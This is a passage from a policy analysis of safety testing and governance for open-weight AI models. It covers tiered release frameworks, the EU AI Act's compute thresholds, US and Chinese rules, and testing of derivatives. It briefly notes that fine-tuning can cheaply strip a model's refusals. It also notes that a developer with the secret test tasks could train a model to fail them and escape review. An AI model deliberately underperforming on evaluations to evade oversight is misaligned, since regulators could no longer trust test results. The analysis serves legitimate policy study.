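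One reply is to keep the baseline fixed. If evaluators compared every model with what was available in, say, January 2026, they would see the total increase. But this would hold the latest developer responsible for everyone's earlier releases. Blocking that developer's release would prevent only the last 5%, since nobody can withdraw the earlier models.

Supporters of the marginal approach can also reply that society adapts between releases. If each model makes attacks 5% more likely to succeed and better defences make them 5% less likely to, attacks remain about as likely to succeed as before. Small steps may be safer than a sudden jump, because each gives defenders some warning. This argument is convincing for software flaws that people can fix in weeks, but much less convincing for biological threats, where defences take years.

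Neither reply covers the case of two developers who are about to publish equally dangerous models. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds almost no risk, given that the other will go ahead, yet together the two releases could cause serious harm. To prevent that, the developers would need an agreement or a rule that binds both.

Marginal risk therefore seems useful for comparing individual releases but poorly suited to setting a limit on their total risk. Tse and colleagues keep the comparison but recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend warrants a stricter threshold. They do not say how much cumulative risk would be too much.

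### Release unless there is evidence of harm

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter dated July 24 with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also want more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and public investment in datasets and evaluation tools.

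The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its own systems.

The letter also compares open weights with open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. The comparison works well for honest users, who want the repaired version, but not for someone who downloaded a model because its safeguards were weak, since that person will keep the old copy. Many signatories also have a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips that run open models, and Meta and Mistral publish them.

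### Release in tiers

A framework from November 2026 by Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety social enterprise, and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have stripped of refusals or trained for harm | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protections | Release in stages, or only to approved users, or run the model as a service while deciding about the weights |
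| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in hacking or biology | Suspend the release |

To choose a zone, developers consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can withstand the harm. Because society's defences can change, whether a given model is acceptable could also change from one year to another. Developers should judge the model's abilities by what a well-resourced group could extract from the weights, and set the danger threshold lower than for a closed model.

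Sorting models into zones is more useful than a choice between fully open and fully closed, and it accounts for attackers modifying the published version. But Tse and colleagues recommend judging the four considerations together, so two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones.

They also suggest running the most intensive tests on models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter ones on models well below it. That comparison can miss a risk, because an open model that is months behind may still be the first to offer criminals a dangerous ability without filters or monitoring.

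Tse and colleagues present the launch of GLM-5.3 as good practice because Zhipu gave the model to selected security partners before publishing the weights. Zhipu helped write the framework, so the company is partly assessing itself. A staged release can give defenders time and reveal problems, but its protection ends when the weights are published. A yellow-zone model's weights should be published only if there has been some improvement during the earlier stages, such as better test results or stronger defences. Anthropic's tests suggest that GLM-5.3's safeguards were still weak when its weights were published.

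Özcan and colleagues also favour tiers, but ask for more evidence before full release. They want developers to fully release a model only when credible evidence shows that people can effectively mitigate its risks.

### Withhold the most dangerous models

In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that developers should not open-source some highly capable models, at least initially, if the extreme risks outweighed the benefits. They recommended other ways to get some of the same benefits, such as giving outside researchers access. The red zone in Tse and colleagues' framework is a version of this position. OpenAI also used a threshold, testing whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to the company's "High" level of danger. The model's score below that threshold was only one of OpenAI's reasons for publishing it.

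A threshold gives developers a clear point at which to stop, if they agree on it in advance and test the model as an attacker would. Its main weakness is that one company's restraint does little if another publishes a similar model. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that he doubts limits on American developers would keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere. He also questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies.

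This is a strong argument against expecting a threshold in one country to work permanently, but a weaker one against a temporary delay. If a rival is four months behind, withholding a model for those four months gives defenders time to use it privately, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. The argument also assumes that the rival won't hold back, which may be something the two sides could negotiate.

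### Build safer open models at home

Hedlin argues that the United States should compete in open models instead of banning them, because a ban would leave the rest of the world using Chinese ones. Under Hedlin's plan, the government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set performance and safety criteria, and would pay only on delivery. Federal agencies would prefer secure American open models where these suit their work, and closed laboratories would sell open developers the right to distil their models.

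Here payment would depend on passing a test, and a developer that failed could still publish its weights. That would reward safety work without a licensing system, if the tests were hard to game. Hedlin also thinks China would be more willing to accept shared safety standards if both countries had open models covered by them.

Safer American models could help the many companies that want a dependable model they can run themselves. They would do much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because a criminal can pick the most useful model available, whoever made it. Hedlin expects American researchers to develop safeguards that are hard to remove and to share them with China. No such safeguard yet withstands the full range of attacks.

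### When the evidence is unclear

The positions differ most when a test is inconclusive. For example, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had too few participants to show whether language models help novices. A developer could get a similar result for a model it is about to release.

| Position | Decision on the inconclusive result |
|---|---|
| Release unless there is evidence of harm (Nvidia) | Publish, because the trial did not demonstrate harm |
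| Release in tiers (Tse and colleagues) | Probably limit access while testing continues |
| Open only with evidence of safety (Özcan and colleagues) | Don't publish yet, because the trial did not demonstrate safety |
| Pay for safer models (Hedlin) | Withhold the payment if the criteria require evidence of safety, but leave the choice to the developer |

More accurate tests would make such cases rarer, but weighing an unlikely disaster against the everyday benefits of an open model would still depend on values as well as evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to require positive evidence of safety only for irreversible releases of models that are close to posing a severe danger, such as helping with a pathogen, and to require evidence of harm before restricting anything else.

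### What the law requires in Europe

The EU AI Act is the clearest current example of a law that can require safety testing of an open model. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. A developer that releases such a model must normally adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model.

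Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Their developers still need the copyright policy and the summary. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission excluded models whose licences require separate commercial agreements or restrict use above a certain scale. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open would probably not qualify, because their licences require an agreement from larger businesses that sell access.

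The exemption also ends if the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The theft requirement matters before release but makes little sense once the weights are public.

The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common approximation is:

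training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model with 50 billion active parameters would cross the threshold at about 33 trillion training tokens. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1 is 4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, less than half the threshold, although R1 was close to the frontier when it came out. Training compute is easy to state, but it is a poor substitute for testing what a model can do. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but only after somebody notices that the model is dangerous.

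Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. The EU AI Act Newsletter reports that the AI Office will continue to rely on technical discussions with developers, its main tool so far.

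The Act covers foreign developers who offer models in the EU, but regulators would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no European business. An order to withdraw a model would also not remove copies already downloaded.

### Orders, promises and recommendations in the United States

The United States has no general federal requirement to test a model before publishing its weights. President Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires agencies to create a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to require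 a licence to develop or release models.

On September 29 the heads of several AI companies signed a separate accord with Trump. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), they promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility of making the commitments law later.

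The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, gives the latest timetable. The six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on December 3 to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and are to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The White House described controls that would keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. These are sensible for models a company runs itself, but they will reveal little about what others do with downloaded weights. The accord also doesn't bind Amazon, which published Ergo two days before the meeting, or any Chinese developer.

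Some lawmakers are more concerned about who uses Chinese models. On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' reliance on them a security risk, as The Record reported that month in "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen". They made nonbinding recommendations to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

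Such a ban could limit dependence on foreign suppliers without making the models less available to criminals. It would also affect widely used models. Hall cites Mozilla's finding that seven of the ten models most used through OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight.

### China's rules

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say they focus mainly on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less on the dangers of advanced models. Because the measures regulate services offered to the public in mainland China, they apply more readily to a company that runs a chatbot on an open model than to a developer that only publishes model weights.

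The national standards committee TC260 addresses open models more directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks of a downloaded model and specify prohibited uses. The framework is guidance rather than law, and neither it nor the 2023 measures seems to set a level of hacking or biological ability at which a developer must withhold weights.

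Zhipu and Moonshot, which publish some of the most capable open models, therefore decide largely for themselves how to test for these dangers before release. The EU could require more of them if their models reach its threshold, but the American promises do not apply to them.

### Who can be made to test?

Only the original developer can test a model before anyone else has the weights. It also knows the training data and usually has the equipment to imitate a skilled attacker. The legal duty to test for dangerous abilities should therefore fall on the developer, even though a government may struggle to enforce it abroad.

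People who publish modified versions of a model are better placed than the original developer to check the effects of their own changes. The EU can treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested doing this when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For R1, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning R1 on a billion tokens would be more than enough to remove its refusals, and takes about 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 6,000 times less than the threshold.

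This rule spares hobbyists unreasonable paperwork but misses the derivatives most likely to help a criminal. A lower computing threshold would also cover thousands of harmless models. It would be better to base the duty on the change itself, so that anyone who publishes a version of a highly capable model with its refusals removed would have to label it and report what it will do. Many such publishers are anonymous, so download sites would have to enforce the requirement.

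Download sites such as Hugging Face could run some tests themselves. Suppose Hugging Face gave 500 harmful requests to each of the 44,000 or so models that account for nearly all its downloads, and allowed 1,000 tokens per answer. At the $4.40 per million tokens that hosts charge for GLM-5.2, generating the answers would cost about $97,000. The actual cost of generating them would be lower, because most of the models are much smaller than GLM-5.2 and many don't write text, but grading the answers would cost extra.

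Automated screening on this scale would help honest users avoid a derivative with damaged safeguards. It would do little to stop criminals, who could use another site or an existing copy. A public ranking of models by how rarely they refuse would make the least restrained ones easier to find, so a site might do better to publish only a warning label. Tse and colleagues note another limit: re-uploaded derivatives do not reliably keep the original's restrictions on use.

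Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an agent receives. A developer can't test every combination of filters, tools and permissions in advance, but a company that runs an open model for others can test its complete system, monitor accounts and update its filters. It makes sense to hold that company responsible for refusals, hijacking and ordinary mistakes in its product.

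| Who | Most useful test | What the test cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | What a skilled attacker could get from the weights | Another developer publishing a similar model |
| Publisher of a derivative | Whether the changes weakened safeguards or added dangerous abilities | Further changes by other people |
| Download site | Automated checks of popular models | Copies spreading elsewhere |
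| Company running the model | The whole system, with filters and tools | Misuse by people who run their own copy |

Dividing the work this way leaves nobody responsible for testing a private copy that a criminal has modified. Only the original developer's worst-case test gives evidence about such a copy, so it is the hardest test to replace. Tse and colleagues treat legal responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question.

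### The secret American framework

The Trump administration decided not to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which it finished by August 1 and discussed with large AI companies at the White House three days later. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites people familiar with the process who said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, and appears to leave out open-weight models. One of them said the administration had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

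If those accounts are right, small open developers don't have to meet the framework. Avoiding the 30-day review could be an advantage, because a month's delay could use up most of a model's time in the lead, as it would have for GLM-5.2. But Nolan reports a fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Companies that work with open weights were also unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

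The exclusion also weakens safety. The framework apparently gives the government early access to closed models but not to open ones, even though the period before release matters most for open models. Chinese developers probably wouldn't give the NSA an unreleased model anyway, but American developers of open models might if the administration invited them and explained the terms.

There are good reasons to keep the framework's test tasks and answers secret. A developer who had the hacking tasks could train a model to fail them and so escape review, and an attacker could learn which abilities the government considers most dangerous. These reasons are much less persuasive for keeping secret the definition of a covered model, the length of the review, the rules for choosing trusted partners or a developer's right to challenge a decision.

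Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than 25 other organisations made a similar distinction in a letter to Trump on September 9. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some details, but asked for the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage and could let those companies shape the rules in their favour. Semafor reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions.

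In August, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked for the public process and standards the administration uses to decide that a model is risky enough to restrict. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration has since declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

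Small developers have difficulty preparing for the government's review. A large company that attended the briefing can ask what the reviewers expect and assign staff to meet it. A start-up can run public tests such as ExploitBench, but it cannot tell whether its score is near the government's threshold, or whether the classified test gives the model more time and better tools. The June order lets developers ask whether a model under development is covered, and lets agencies share assessments "as appropriate", but this helps only if small companies can use the process.

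CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 shows that the government can publish its methods without revealing dangerous material. The administration could also publish the methods for its classified test, describe the threshold in words, and offer to run the test for small developers. An open developer could then learn the result while it could still keep the weights private.
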